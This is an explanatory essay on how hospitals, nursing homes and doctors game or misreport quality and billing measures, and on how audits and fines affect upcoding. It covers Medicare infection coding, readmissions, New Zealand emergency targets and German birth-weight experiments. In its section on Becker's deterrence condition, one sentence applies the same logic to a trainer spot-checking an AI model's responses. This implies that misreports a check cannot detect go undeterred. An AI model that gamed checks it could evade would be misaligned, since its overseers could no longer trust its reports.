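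If all hospitals reported honestly, those in the strict states should record fewer infections acquired on the ward and more infections present on admission. These hospitals appear to give somewhat better care. Fewer of their patients die of heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia, and they do better on nearly all the published measures of routine care, including the prompt removal of urinary catheters after surgery. They also perform more tasks on time, so they should be better at finding an infection soon after a patient arrives.

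Bastani and colleagues write this as a model. Let p be the probability that a patient arrives with an infection, and αp the probability that the patient catches one on the ward, where a lower α means better care. The hospital wrongly records a share ε₁ of the infections present on arrival as ward infections and misses a share ε₂. It records a share δ₁ of ward infections as present on admission and leaves out a share δ₂. The recorded rates are then

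recorded as present on admission = p(1 − ε₁ − ε₂) + αpδ₁

recorded as acquired on the ward = αp(1 − δ₁ − δ₂) + pε₁

In a hypothetical example, ten patients in each group of states arrive at hospital with an infection. Hospitals in the strict states find nine of these infections and miss one, and four more patients become infected on the wards, so honest records show nine infections on admission and four on the ward. Hospitals in the other states find only eight of the ten in time, record another as a ward infection and miss the last. Five more patients become infected on their wards, so honest records would show eight infections on admission and six on the ward. If these hospitals relabel three of the five real ward infections as present on admission, their records show eleven on admission and three on the ward, and their wards appear safer than those in the strict states.

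Medicare's claims for 2009 and 2010 show this reversed pattern. After adjustment for patients' medical history and other traits, hospitals in the strict states recorded about 1.2 fewer infections per 1,000 stays as present on admission, and about 0.5 more per 1,000 as acquired in the hospital. Sicker patients in the other states could explain the first difference but would make the second harder to explain, because they should also have caught more infections in the hospital.

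States might also have passed strict rules because they had bad infection problems. To account for this, the researchers predicted each state's strictness from its taxes, spending and labour rules, which should have no direct link to infections. They then analysed ward infections using the predicted strictness instead of the actual rules, and the difference remained. States with a reporting system, whatever its content, did not differ significantly from those without one.

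To estimate how many infections were relabelled, Bastani and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that after adjustment patients in both groups of states are equally likely to arrive with an infection. They then count all the excess infections recorded as present on admission outside the strict states as relabelled ward infections. This gives 10,817 claims a year out of 58,520, or 18.5 percent. They call the estimate conservative because they assume that hospitals in the strict states relabel no infections.

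The combined analysis of both infections gives a smaller excess than the two separate analyses behind that total. Multiplying it by the 6.9 million yearly stays outside the strict states gives about 8,400 claims. The estimate would also be too high if patients differ between states in ways that push the two rates apart. For example, if hospitals outside the strict states receive more people from nursing homes but discharge patients sooner, they would correctly record more infections on arrival and fewer on the ward, and the model would count the difference as misreporting. The state comparison is good evidence that some relabelling occurred, but weaker evidence that it affected nearly a fifth of the claims.

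The estimated cost of about $200 million a year is even less certain. About $173 million comes from 1,561 central-line infections, each valued at $110,800, and the range for that part runs from $2.2 million to $989 million. Bastani and colleagues took the value per case from a study of what infections add to the cost of care, but Medicare pays fixed prices that do not follow the cost of each case. A half-point rise in a stay's weight is worth $3,380 at the 2026 base rate. If each of the 10,817 claims had gained that much, the total would be about $37 million. The true figure is probably lower, because Calderwood and colleagues rarely found any effect on payment.

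The claims don't show whether staff relabelled infections on purpose. Bastani and colleagues point out that heavier penalties could make misreporting worse, because a hospital can avoid a penalty by relabelling infections or by not looking for them. Hospitals that report carefully would then pay penalties that less careful hospitals avoid.

### Readmissions and the length of the claim form

Medicare's programme to reduce readmissions seemed at first to be a clear success. Congress created it in March 2010, and from October 2012 Medicare cut payments to hospitals whose patients returned within 30 days more often than expected. The penalties initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Readmission rates for these conditions, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell quickly between the law's passage and the first penalties.

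Adjusted readmission rates, like adjusted death rates, fall when patients' records list more illnesses, even if just as many patients are readmitted. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most of the decline in adjusted readmission rates came from higher risk scores rather than fewer readmissions, but they couldn't tell whether patients were sicker or hospitals were recording more diagnoses.

In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) traced much of the rise in risk scores to a change in the electronic format for Medicare claims. Until 2011 the format had room for only nine or ten diagnoses. A new format allowed 25, and CMS encouraged hospitals to adopt it from January 2011. In November 2010, 81 percent of hospital stays had nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, 15 percent did, and 70 percent had eleven or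 more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed, as one would expect if hospitals were listing diagnoses that had not fitted before.

To remove the effect, Ody and colleagues recalculated the risk scores using only the first nine diagnoses on every claim, before and after the change. Hospitals had always listed the diagnoses that matter most for readmission risk near the top, so the shortened list shows roughly what the old format would have shown. With all diagnoses included, the adjusted readmission rate fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster after the law than before it. With only nine, it fell 0.54 points a year faster. The longer form therefore accounts for 48 percent of the decline credited to the programme.

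This inflation did not come from gaming. The programme calculates a patient's risk mainly from claims in the previous twelve months and ignores many diagnoses that appear only during the stay. To manipulate the score, a hospital would have had to add diagnoses during earlier visits, before it knew which patients it would later admit with heart failure or pneumonia. The timing also fits the new format much better than the threat of penalties. The extra diagnoses may well have been accurate and made the records more complete. The trend was misleading because researchers compared risk scores based on a short list of diagnoses with scores based on a longer one.

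The programme's defenders can point to the other half of the decline, which totals 1.35 percentage points over the 30 months between the law and the first penalties. The starting rate was about 20.5 percent, so this would be a useful improvement if the programme caused it.

Earlier studies credited the penalties with reducing readmissions because rates had fallen further for the penalized conditions and hospitals than for others. But the penalized groups had started with higher readmission rates. If one rate falls from 20 to 19 percent and another from 10 to 9.5 percent, the first drops by twice as many percentage points, though both fall by a twentieth. Ody and colleagues compared the declines in percentage terms and found no significant difference between the penalized conditions and other conditions at the same hospitals, or between penalized hospitals and the small rural hospitals that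 the programme exempts.

The programme may have had no effect, or it may have reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as people had thought. Within a hospital, an effect on all patients is plausible, since better discharge instructions help patients with any disease. It is harder to see why hospitals exempt from the penalties would improve equally. However, the comparison with those hospitals is too imprecise to rule out either an added benefit of about one percentage point at penalised hospitals over the 30 months or no added benefit at all.

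Readmission counts can also fall because patients are treated elsewhere. Someone who comes back to the emergency department, or spends a night in hospital under "observation", does not count as readmitted. Ody and colleagues mention the concern that the programme made hospitals less willing to readmit patients who needed it. If so, readmissions would really have fallen, but patients would be no better off.

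### The six-hour target in New Zealand

In 2009 New Zealand's government told its hospitals that 95 percent of emergency patients should be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. It didn't pay them for meeting the target, but the health ministry published each district's results every three months, and the minister put pressure on the chief executives of districts that did badly. England had earlier set a similar target with financial rewards and penalties, and independent audits there found falsified times.

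Hospital staff in New Zealand recorded when each patient arrived and left, and nobody outside checked the times. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals that together handled more than a quarter of the country's emergency visits. On paper all four improved greatly between mid-2009 and the end of 2012:

| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 |
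|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% |

The researchers had no second record of the times, so they looked for signs of manipulation in the recorded ones. They took all patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes. About one in ten of these should have stayed exactly 360 minutes, the longest stay that still met the target. After the target began, the share rose well above that, reaching 24 percent at Hospital 2 in 2011. Ordinary rounding does not explain the excess, because it appeared only after the target began at every hospital except Hospital 2, which had introduced its own six-hour limit in 2008.

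Another trace was a spike in departures just before the deadline. Tenbensel and colleagues measured the spike as the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before six hours, minus the average percentage for the 15-minute periods on either side. If 9 percent leave in those last minutes, 4 percent in the period before and 2 percent in the period after, the spike is 6 percentage points. In 2009 only Hospital 2 had a noticeable spike. By 2012 the spike was about 4 points at three hospitals and over 8 at Hospital 1. A spike alone is ambiguous, since staff may really have hurried to find a bed at five hours and fifty minutes.

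One of the researchers interviewed clinicians and managers 68 times about how the target was working. The researcher didn't ask about gaming, but people at all four hospitals brought up clock-stopping, in which staff recorded patients as having left while the patients were still in the department waiting for a porter, an ambulance or a bed. One interviewee at Hospital 2 called the practice unsafe, and another at Hospital 3 objected that staff needed to know who was in the department.

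As patients approached six hours, hospitals also moved some of them into short-stay units, where their time no longer counted towards the target. This can be good care for someone who needs observation, or a way to avoid a breach. Hospital 4 also counted as emergency patients people whom family doctors had sent straight to its short-stay unit. In 2012, 24 percent of its recorded emergency patients had stayed for less than 15 minutes. If 24 of every 100 patients meet the target automatically, 71 of the other 76, or 93.4 percent, must still leave on time for the hospital to reach 95 percent. The extra patients alone therefore cannot account for a rise from 55.5 to 97.8 percent.

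Some of the improvement was real. According to Tenbensel and colleagues, patients benefited during the first 18 months, probably because hospitals moved them through more efficiently, and these gains would have been unlikely without the target. Gaming then intensified. It was most common at hospitals close to the target, and it grew at Hospitals 3 and 4 after they opened new short-stay space. At Hospital 1, which had little money for beds or staff, managers put heavy pressure on the emergency department, and its staff resorted to moving patients into corridors and other units. The data don't show how much of the rise at each hospital was real, because the traces show that staff altered recorded times but not how many they altered.

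A fixed deadline can distort even a measure based on deaths. Berenson and Rice cite a study of heart surgery by Maxwell and colleagues, in which hospitals' results depended on deaths within 30 days of the operation. Deaths jumped on day 31. The dates were presumably correct, but doctors seem to have delayed decisions to withdraw treatment until the 30 days were over.

### Falls that nursing homes left out

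Nursing home staff assess their own residents on a standard form, which records any falls and how serious the injuries were. CMS uses these forms to calculate the share of residents who had a serious fall, and publishes it to help families choose a home. The figure for long-stay residents also counts towards each home's one-to-five-star rating. Medicare did not yet tie payment to this figure in the period studied, but planned to. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities in US Nursing Home Ratings* describes how the same forms supply the pressure ulcer figures in the star ratings.

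A nursing home resident who breaks a hip usually goes to hospital, and the hospital bills Medicare separately. The hospital has no stake in the nursing home's rating, so its bill is a good second record of the fall. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS OIG, 2025) used hospital claims from July 2022 to June 2023 to identify falls with major injuries among patients who had left a nursing home within a day of entering hospital. It found that the homes had not reported 18,369 of these 42,236 falls.

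Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues had made the same comparison with records from 2011 to 2015 and found that nursing homes reported 57.5 percent of 150,828 serious falls. About 43 percent thus went unreported in both periods, despite years of published ratings. Home health agencies, which provide nursing care in people's own homes, failed to properly report 55 percent of serious falls, according to HHS OIG (2026).

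Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that HHS OIG found. Some link is inevitable, because leaving out falls lowers the published rate. For a family choosing a home, a very low rate may therefore reflect poor reporting rather than safe care. HHS OIG could not calculate the correct rates because its method covers only falls that led to a hospital stay paid for by Medicare.

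The pattern of omissions only partly fits a deliberate effort to protect ratings. For-profit homes left out 45 percent of falls, non-profit homes 39 percent and government homes 33 percent, as one would expect if money mattered. But homes left out 54 percent of falls among short-stay residents and only 27 percent among long-stay residents, whose falls count towards the star ratings. If ratings were the main motive, homes should have left out a larger share of long-stay residents' falls. Staff know short-stay residents less well and may not hear from the hospital how bad an injury was, although CMS expects them to correct the form when they do. States also varied widely, from 21 percent of falls missing in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC, and differences in training or inspection may explain part of this. HHS OIG did not investigate why homes failed to report falls.

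### Patients whom English family doctors excluded

A provider can also raise its score by removing patients from the calculation. Since 2004 the National Health Service has based part of family doctors' pay on the share of their patients who meet clinical targets, such as a blood-pressure limit for people with diabetes. Doctors may exclude patients who refuse treatment or for whom the target is medically unsuitable. If 70 of 100 patients meet a target and the doctor excludes ten of the others, the score rises from 70 to 78 percent with no change in anyone's health.

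Without the exclusions, doctors would have a reason to push treatment on people it might harm, or to avoid taking such patients. In a 2008 study of English practices in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Tim Doran and colleagues found that the typical practice excluded 5.3 percent of patients. They estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5 percent of the scheme's cost, and saw little evidence of widespread gaming. But Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, who studied Scottish practices under the same scheme, found differences in exclusion rates, both between and within practices, that suggested some doctors used exclusions to raise their scores. Even if they did, excluding about 5 percent of patients could inflate scores only modestly at most practices.

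### Improvements that are probably real

*Impact of COVID-19 Pandemic on Central-Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections* (Patel, Weiner-Lastinger and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ratio of actual to expected central-line infections in American hospitals fell by 31 percent from 2015 to 2019. The figure comes from the CDC surveillance network that Lee and colleagues had used to check the bills. By 2015, however, CMS was using the network's counts to set penalties. This gave hospitals a financial reason to report fewer cases there too, so the network was no longer an independent check. Much of the decline is still probably real, because the rates were already falling before CMS tied payment to them.

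Berenson and Rice describe other gains that owed little to payment for results. By a federal estimate, hospital-acquired conditions fell by 17 percent between 2010 and 2013, which prevented about 50,000 deaths. In those years CMS was funding networks in which hospitals shared methods for preventing harm. Berenson and Rice think the networks deserve much of the credit, since studies of earlier financial penalties had found only small effects. This is a reasonable guess, but nearly all hospitals took part, which left no comparison group for measuring the networks' effect.

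Their other example can be checked against a firmer second record, the national death rate from coronary heart disease. Hospitals greatly shortened the time between a heart-attack patient's arrival and the procedure that reopens the blocked artery, after medical societies campaigned for simple changes in routine and CMS published the times. The death rate fell by about 38 percent from 2003 to 2013. Hospitals can't lower that rate by changing their codes, but better prevention and drugs must also have contributed to the fall.

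The table sets the recorded result in each case beside the best available check.

| Case | Recorded result | Independent record or comparison | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter infections on hospital bills, 2008 | Immediate drop of 25% (blood-vessel catheters) and 13% (bladder catheters) | No change in surveillance counts when the policy began | Mostly coding; a small real gain is possible |
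| Infections marked present on admission, 2009–10 | 58,520 claims a year outside the strict states | Up to 10,817 more than the strict states' rates imply | Relabelled ward infections, deliberate or not; size uncertain |
| Readmissions, 2010–12 | Extra fall of 2.6 percentage points | 1.35 points when every claim is cut to nine diagnoses; similar percentage falls where no penalty applied | About half from the new claim format; cause of the rest unclear |
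| Emergency stays in New Zealand, 2009–12 | Share within six hours up by 14 to 42 points | No independent times; traces of altered times at all four hospitals | Real gains in the first 18 months, then growing manipulation |
| Serious falls in nursing homes, 2022–23 | 23,867 reported | 42,236 in hospital claims | Omission, from poor record-keeping, concern for ratings or both |
| Family doctors' targets in England | Scores calculated without the 5.3% of patients whom a typical practice excluded | No independent check of the reasons for exclusion | Mostly legitimate; some gaming likely |
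| Central-line infections, 2015–19 | Ratio to expected infections down 31% | None: the surveillance counts now affect payment | Probably real in large part |

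## Do audits and fines make reports honest?

A payer that distrusts its coded records can check some of them against better evidence and penalise the provider for false entries. Whether the provider then does better by reporting honestly depends on how likely the check is to find a false entry and how much the provider loses when it does. Economists have expressed this as a simple condition, and two laboratory experiments on upcoding have tested how people behave under it.

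### When misreporting pays

The condition comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to be better off than they would be by keeping it. Suppose that a false code earns a provider G more than the true one, and that a provider whom the payer catches ends up L worse off than an honest one. If p is the chance of detection, misreporting raises the provider's average income when

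(1 − p)G > pL

so it stops paying once p reaches G/(G + L).

For example, a hospital might gain $3,380 by falsely marking an infection caught on the ward as present on admission. If Medicare only takes back the overpayment, the hospital profits on average unless auditors catch every false mark. If the hospital must also pay a penalty equal to the gain, auditors have to catch half of the false marks to remove the expected profit. If they catch only 10 percent, the penalty must be nine times the gain, or $30,420.

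Real penalties can be much smaller. Groß (2021), in *Four Contributions to Experimental Health Economics*, notes that German hospitals that overcharged used to only have to repay the difference. A reform added a fine, which in 2020 was 10 percent of the difference and at least €300. Recording a newborn's weight as just below 1,500 grams brings in about €13,400 more, so the fine would be about €1,340, and misreporting would pay unless insurers caught about 91 percent of such cases.

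The chance of detecting a false entry, p, is lower than the chance of an audit if auditors can miss the entry. If no audit can expose it, p is zero, and neither more audits nor heavier fines will deter it. The same applies to a trainer who runs a strong check on some of an AI model's responses.

Becker also asks how a government should choose between more detection and heavier punishment. Detection requires staff, whereas a fine only transfers money. If offenders care only about average income, halving the chance of detection and doubling the punishment leaves the incentive unchanged and saves money. The cheapest policy is then a tiny chance of an enormous fine, which works even better on offenders who dislike risk. Yet people with experience of the courts commonly say that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's framework, that would mean offenders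 like risk.

In *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, Leder-Luis and Malani (2025) apply the same reasoning to medical bills. They point out that an enormous fine has little effect on a company that cannot pay it. But a provider who dislikes risk or feels bad about lying needs less deterrence than the condition suggests.

### How often a payer would audit

Mougeot and Naegelen (2018) show that, without audits, no payment scheme under which severe cases get more treatment than mild ones is guaranteed to deter upcoding. But audits cost money, and once they have made every provider report honestly, the payer has little to recover from further audits. Providers who realise this may doubt that the audits will continue.

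*Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2008) models a hospital that can raise its reported activity by improving quality, which attracts patients, or by manipulating its records. The paper compares a payer that can commit to an audit policy in advance with one that can't.

A payer that has not committed to an audit policy in advance audits more when reported activity is high, according to a later version of the paper, *Manipulation and auditing of public sector contracts* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2013). The hospital can therefore avoid audits by reporting less activity, which it does by cutting both manipulation and quality. Auditing whoever reports most may thus discourage good care as well as false coding.

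With a fixed price, the 2008 model predicts that a payer able to commit will audit more often than one that can't, and will get better quality but also more manipulation. The number of audits is therefore a poor guide to how honest the records are. If the payer can also choose the price, the result depends on how quality and manipulation combine in the reported total. The two payers do equally well if quality and manipulation are added together. If they are multiplied, the payer that can't commit audits more intensively and faces less manipulation, but is worse off overall.

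### Six newborns and a scale

*The effects of audits and fines on upcoding in neonatology* (Groß, Jürges and Wiesen, 2021) tested audits and fines on 197 students who played hospital staff recording birth weights. In the laboratory, unlike in a hospital, the researchers knew every true weight.

Each student saw the true weights of six premature babies, one at a time and in random order: 1,200, 1,250, 1,300, 1,350, 1,400 and 1,500 grams. The student then recorded a weight for each baby, in steps of 50 grams. An entry below 1,250 grams paid €3.80, one from 1,250 to 1,499 grams paid €2.00, and one of 1,500 grams or more paid €1.20. The student kept this payment minus a treatment cost that depended on the true weight. For the 1,300-gram baby, an honest entry lost the student €0.30, while an entry of 1,200 grams earned €1.50. Each student also received a fixed €4.00. The students knew that a false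 entry would not affect a baby's care, which depended only on its true weight.

The audit compared the recorded birth weight with the baby's weight a day later, when a newborn may have lost up to 5 percent. A baby born at 1,500 grams still weighs at least 1,425 grams the next day, so the audit would expose an entry of 1,400 grams but not one of 1,450 grams. In general, it could not detect a misreport of 50 grams but always detected one of 100 grams or more.

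The students' opportunities therefore depended on the baby's weight. For the babies of 1,300, 1,350 and 1,400 grams, any misreport that raised the payment was detectable. For the 1,250-gram baby, the profitable misreport of 1,200 grams was undetectable. For the 1,500-gram baby, the student could report 1,450 grams, which was undetectable and raised the payment by €0.80, or 1,200 grams, which was detectable and raised it by €2.60.

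One group of students faced no audit. A second faced a 10 percent chance of an audit with no fine, so students caught misreporting were told so but kept the money. The other two groups faced audits with a fine, one with a 10 percent chance of an audit and the other with a 75 percent chance. A single detected misreport cost a student the earnings from all six babies, leaving only the fixed €4.00.

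The payoff figures in Groß's appendix show what each way of reporting would earn, including the fixed sum:

| Way of reporting | If no audit takes place | If an audit with a fine takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight honest | €3.90 | €3.90 |
| Only the misreports that an audit cannot detect | €6.50 | €6.50 |
| The most profitable misreport for every baby | €13.70 | €4.00 |

At a 10 percent audit rate, the boldest way of reporting earns €12.73 on average, almost twice the €6.50 from safe misreports. The two earn the same at an audit rate of about 74 percent, and at 75 percent the boldest way earns slightly less, €6.43 on average. A student who cared only about average income would therefore ignore the 10 percent audit, with or without a fine, and would make only the safe misreports under the 75 percent audit.

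### What the students did

The percentages below adjust for the students' age, sex, field of study, personality and score on an integrity questionnaire. The raw percentages are similar.

| | No audit | 10% audit, no fine | 10% audit, fine | 75% audit, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 38 | 65 | 38 |
| Honest at 1,300–1,400 g | 12.4% | 19.8% | 52.4% | 73.8% |
| Honest at 1,250 g | 7.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 21.7% |
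| Honest at 1,500 g | 4.3% | 3.5% | 16.3% | 17.4% |
| Detectable upcoding at 1,500 g | 76.2% | 57.8% | 24.9% | 7.8% |
| Undetectable upcoding at 1,500 g | 19.5% | 38.7% | 58.8% | 74.8% |
| Average overpayment per baby | €1.59 | €1.43 | €1.02 | €0.54 |

When every profitable misreport was detectable, audits without a fine raised honest reporting by only 7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Adding the fine raised it by another 33 points, and increasing the audit rate from 10 to 75 percent added 21 more.

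The strictest policy worked better at these weights than the 73.8 percent in the last group suggests. Each profitable misreport in that group cost the payer €1.80, and the average overpayment was €0.19, which implies that students upcoded only about one baby in ten. Most of the other wrong entries stayed within the correct payment class, so they did not raise the payment.

### Why a small chance of a fine had such a large effect

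Under a 10 percent audit with a fine, half of the reports at 1,300 to 1,400 grams were honest, although upcoding always gave a higher income on average. Risk aversion could explain this in principle, but it would have to be extreme. A student who chose only safe misreports took a certain €6.50 over a gamble that paid €13.70 nine times in ten and €4.00 at worst.

Groß and colleagues suggest that a fine also signals that false reporting is misbehaviour. The group that faced an audit without a fine is a useful comparison because its instructions also called a detected misreport a "serious fake entry". Without a fine, the label and the prospect of discovery did little to reduce misreporting. But the instructions also made clear that detection would not affect the student's pay, which some students may have taken as permission to misreport.

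Most students behaved as if they wanted to avoid getting caught and were otherwise happy to misreport. If the fine had worked mainly by appealing to their consciences, honest reporting should have risen at every weight. But at 1,250 grams, where the profitable lie was safe, honest reporting was 5.7 percent with the 10 percent audit and fine, against 7.4 percent with no audit. At 1,500 grams the fine raised honest reporting from 3.5 to 16.3 percent, so it may have appealed to some students' consciences. Students may also have treated a 10 percent chance as larger than it was, which people often do with small risks.

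The payoffs support this reading. An honest student left with €3.90 and a student who cheated and paid the fine left with €4.00, so the fine could not make complete honesty the most profitable choice, even if an audit was certain. It could only make detectable misreports less attractive than undetectable ones.

### From detectable to undetectable misreports

Across the four groups, detectable upcoding of the 1,500-gram baby fell from 76.2 to 7.8 percent, while undetectable upcoding rose from 19.5 to 74.8 percent. Honest reporting rose by only 13 percentage points. Raising the audit rate from 10 to 75 percent increased honest reporting at this weight by about one point, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

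The payer still saved a lot of money. Across the five babies that students could upcode, its average overpayment was 66 percent lower in the group with the strictest policy than in the group with no audit. At 1,500 grams alone it was 62 percent lower, mainly because the safe lie cost the payer less. A student who entered 1,450 grams instead of 1,200 was still lying, but reduced the overpayment by 69 percent, from €2.60 to €0.80. These savings exclude audit costs and any income from fines.

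Savings are therefore a misleading measure of honesty. Students recorded the 1,500-gram baby as lighter than 1,500 grams about 96 percent of the time with no audit, and still about 83 percent of the time under the strictest policy. Someone who used the records made under that policy to count babies born under 1,500 grams, or to adjust a hospital's death rate for them, would be misled almost as badly as with no audit.

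Misreporting also became concentrated in cases the audit could not detect. The babies of 1,250 and 1,500 grams accounted for 46 percent of the overpayment with no audit and 79 percent under the strictest policy. More frequent audits of the same kind could do little about misreporting they cannot detect, so Groß and colleagues recommend reducing the audit's measurement error instead. That might mean having a second person weigh the baby at birth, so that auditors don't have to allow for a day's weight loss.

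The suspicious birth weights in German hospital records most resemble the laboratory entries for the 1,250-gram baby. Even under the strictest policy, nearly four in five reports for that baby were dishonest.

Evidence from Chile suggests that officials in the field also move away from what auditors check. Government buyers there could hold an auction or award a contract directly. *Distortion by Audit* finds that auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many infractions. After audits, buyers held fewer auctions. The audits therefore pushed them towards direct contracts, which generally involve less competition and possibly higher prices.

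### How far the laboratory results carry

*Dishonesty in health care practice* (Hennig-Schmidt, Jürges and Wiesen, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of task and the same pattern of results. A random audit with a fine reduced dishonesty overall, but undetectable upcoding rose as detectable upcoding fell. Honesty in reporting was also related to participants' sex, medical background and integrity.

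This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the later experiment reused data from the earlier one. Of its 197 students, 98 had taken part in Bonn in 2014 and 2015, in a group with no audit or a group with a 10 percent audit and a fine. The other 99 took part in Cologne in 2019, and only 23 of them were in those two groups. The groups that faced an audit without a fine or a 75 percent audit consisted entirely of Cologne students.

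The estimated effect of adding a fine therefore comes mostly from comparing students in Cologne with students tested in a Bonn laboratory four or five years earlier. Groß found no significant difference between the cities in the students' age, sex, field of study or upcoding, but with only 23 Cologne students, these tests could reliably detect only a large difference. The gap of 33 percentage points is probably too wide for the change of city to explain, but the exact size of the fine's effect is uncertain. The evidence for a shift towards undetectable misreports is stronger, because the earlier experiment found it among Bonn students alone.

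*Monitoring institutions in healthcare markets* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and Waibel, 2021) describes a related experiment in which people playing doctors could give too much or too little treatment, or overcharge for it, and paid a fine if monitoring caught them. In this experiment too, according to Groß and colleagues, wrong treatment became less common as audits became more frequent.

The birth-weight experiment is a poor guide to how often hospital staff cheat, because it tested students with only a few euros at stake. About 61 percent of the participants studied medicine, and their average age was 23. They reported anonymously, with no colleagues to notice a false entry and no patients it could affect. A nurse or doctor who falsifies a weight risks their career, and the money usually goes to the hospital. In the experiment, reporting honestly also left a student €0.10 short over the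 six babies, which gave students an excuse as well as a reason to cheat.

For these reasons, misreporting when nobody checks is probably less common in hospitals than in the laboratory, and the staff in Jürges and Köberlein's hospital data did misreport more selectively than the students. The direction of the students' responses is more likely to carry over to hospitals than the percentages are, because a hospital that wants to avoid a fine has the same reason to prefer errors that auditors cannot prove.

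The laboratory audit also never accused an honest student, which is unrealistic because a hospital auditor and a doctor can look at the same chart and disagree about the diagnosis. In Leder-Luis and Malani's model, a provider that reports its diagnosis truthfully can still be liable because the audit reaches a different one. Such false accusations are unjust, and they also weaken deterrence. If auditors impose the same penalty on 30 percent of false claims and 10 percent of honest ones, a provider that switches to honest reporting lowers its risk of a penalty by only 20 percentage points.

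## What did audit programmes achieve in practice?

Audit programmes differ in how they choose records, what they check the records against and what happens when they find an error. Some payers draw records at random, and others pick the ones that look wrong. Most compare the code with the patient's chart, which the provider also wrote. A provider found in error usually repays the overpayment and only sometimes pays more.

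| Programme | How the auditor chooses records | What the auditor compares them with | What follows an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's recovery audits of hospitals | Software flags suspicious claims | The patient's chart | Repayment |
| Medicare's validation audits of private insurers | A sample of a plan's members | Charts that the insurer sends in | Repayment, for the sample or for the whole plan |
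| Medicare's error-rate programme | A random sample of claims | The chart and the billing rules | Mainly a published national error rate |
| German insurers' audits of hospitals | Bills that the insurer doubts | The patient's chart | Repayment, and since the reform a fine |
| American whistleblower lawsuits | An insider reports the fraud | Whatever the insider and investigators can show | Up to three times the loss, plus penalties |

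### Recovery audits of hospital admissions

Some of the best field evidence on audits comes from a programme that pays private firms to find mistaken Medicare payments. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied the programme's audits of unnecessary hospital admissions. Unnecessary admissions and false codes both bring a hospital money that the patient's condition does not justify, but a hospital that admits someone needlessly does provide the stay it bills for.

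Medicare's fixed price per stay can make short stays very profitable. MedPAC found that the ratio of payments to costs was twice as high for short stays as for longer ones. In 2011 Medicare let four firms, each with its own region, reclaim payments for unnecessary admissions. A firm's software flagged a claim, and a nurse or medical coder then asked the hospital for the chart. In their 2011 reviews, the firms found no error in 57 percent of cases, an overpayment in 37 percent and an underpayment in 6 percent. Hospitals had to return overpayments but owed no penalty, although the firms could refer suspected fraud to the authorities. The firms earned 9 to 12.5 percent of the payments they corrected. Total reclaimed payments rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012, and at the peak the firms audited 4 percent of all admissions.

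The firms looked where they expected errors, so heavily audited hospitals differed from the rest. A simple comparison would mix the effect of the audits with the reasons for them. Shi avoided this problem in two ways.

One approach was to compare neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of regional borders. The firms covering the Northeast and the West audited much more than those covering the Midwest and the South, so these neighbours could face very different audit rates. Shi examined how they changed after 2011. To keep a hospital's own bad record from driving the result, Shi measured audit pressure by how often the same firm audited other hospitals. Where the share of admissions audited was one percentage point higher (an increase of 46 percent), admissions fell by 2 percent. Hospitals cut back mostly on short stays and on diagnoses with high error rates, and the effect persisted after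 the firms reduced their auditing.

Shi estimates that the programme saved Medicare more than $9 billion from 2011 to 2015, or $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on monitoring. Repayments made up 11 percent of the savings from an additional audit, and the other 89 percent came from later admissions that hospitals decided not to make. Officials had judged the programme's cost-effectiveness by repayments alone, which left out most of the savings.

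### Did the audits harm patients?

A hospital that fears an audit might also turn away people who need a bed. Shi's other comparison tests for this using the Two Midnights rule of 2013. The rule stopped the firms from questioning whether a stay was necessary if the patient had spent two midnights in the hospital, counting from arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. on Monday passes the second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrives at 1 a.m. on Tuesday needs 47 hours, so admitting the later patient carries a greater risk of an audit.

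Shi used emergency department data from Florida to compare patients who arrived shortly before midnight with those who arrived shortly after. The later arrivals were somewhat older and sicker, both before and after the rule took effect. Once it did, hospitals admitted fewer of the later arrivals. Among those of moderate severity, the chance of admission fell by as much as 25 percent. The later arrivals did not become more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in the group where admissions fell most.

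This is fairly good evidence that the hospitals mainly cut admissions of little value. But the data do not record deaths and would not show harm that took longer than a month to appear. They also provide little evidence about patients who arrive at noon.

For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration, mostly as a one-time expense in 2011. Many bought software that checks a patient's record against the payer's rules while the doctor is still deciding whether to admit the patient. If we count the hospitals' spending as well as Medicare's, each dollar spent saved Medicare $4 to $5, compared with $24 to $29 when we count Medicare's spending alone. Some of that saving was income the hospitals lost rather than a reduction in the care provided.

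At least some hospitals seem to have used this software to decide whom to admit. The hospitals that already had it were the ones that cut admissions after midnight. A hospital could also use it to learn which words in a chart satisfy an auditor, but better wording alone would not have reduced admissions.

### Why repayment alone had an effect

The condition for profitable misreporting implies that an audit that only takes back the overpayment should deter hardly anyone from false coding, because a hospital that is caught returns the extra money and is no worse off than an honest one. Such an audit could deter unnecessary admissions, because a hospital that must return the payment for a whole stay has already spent money on the patient and cannot recover it.

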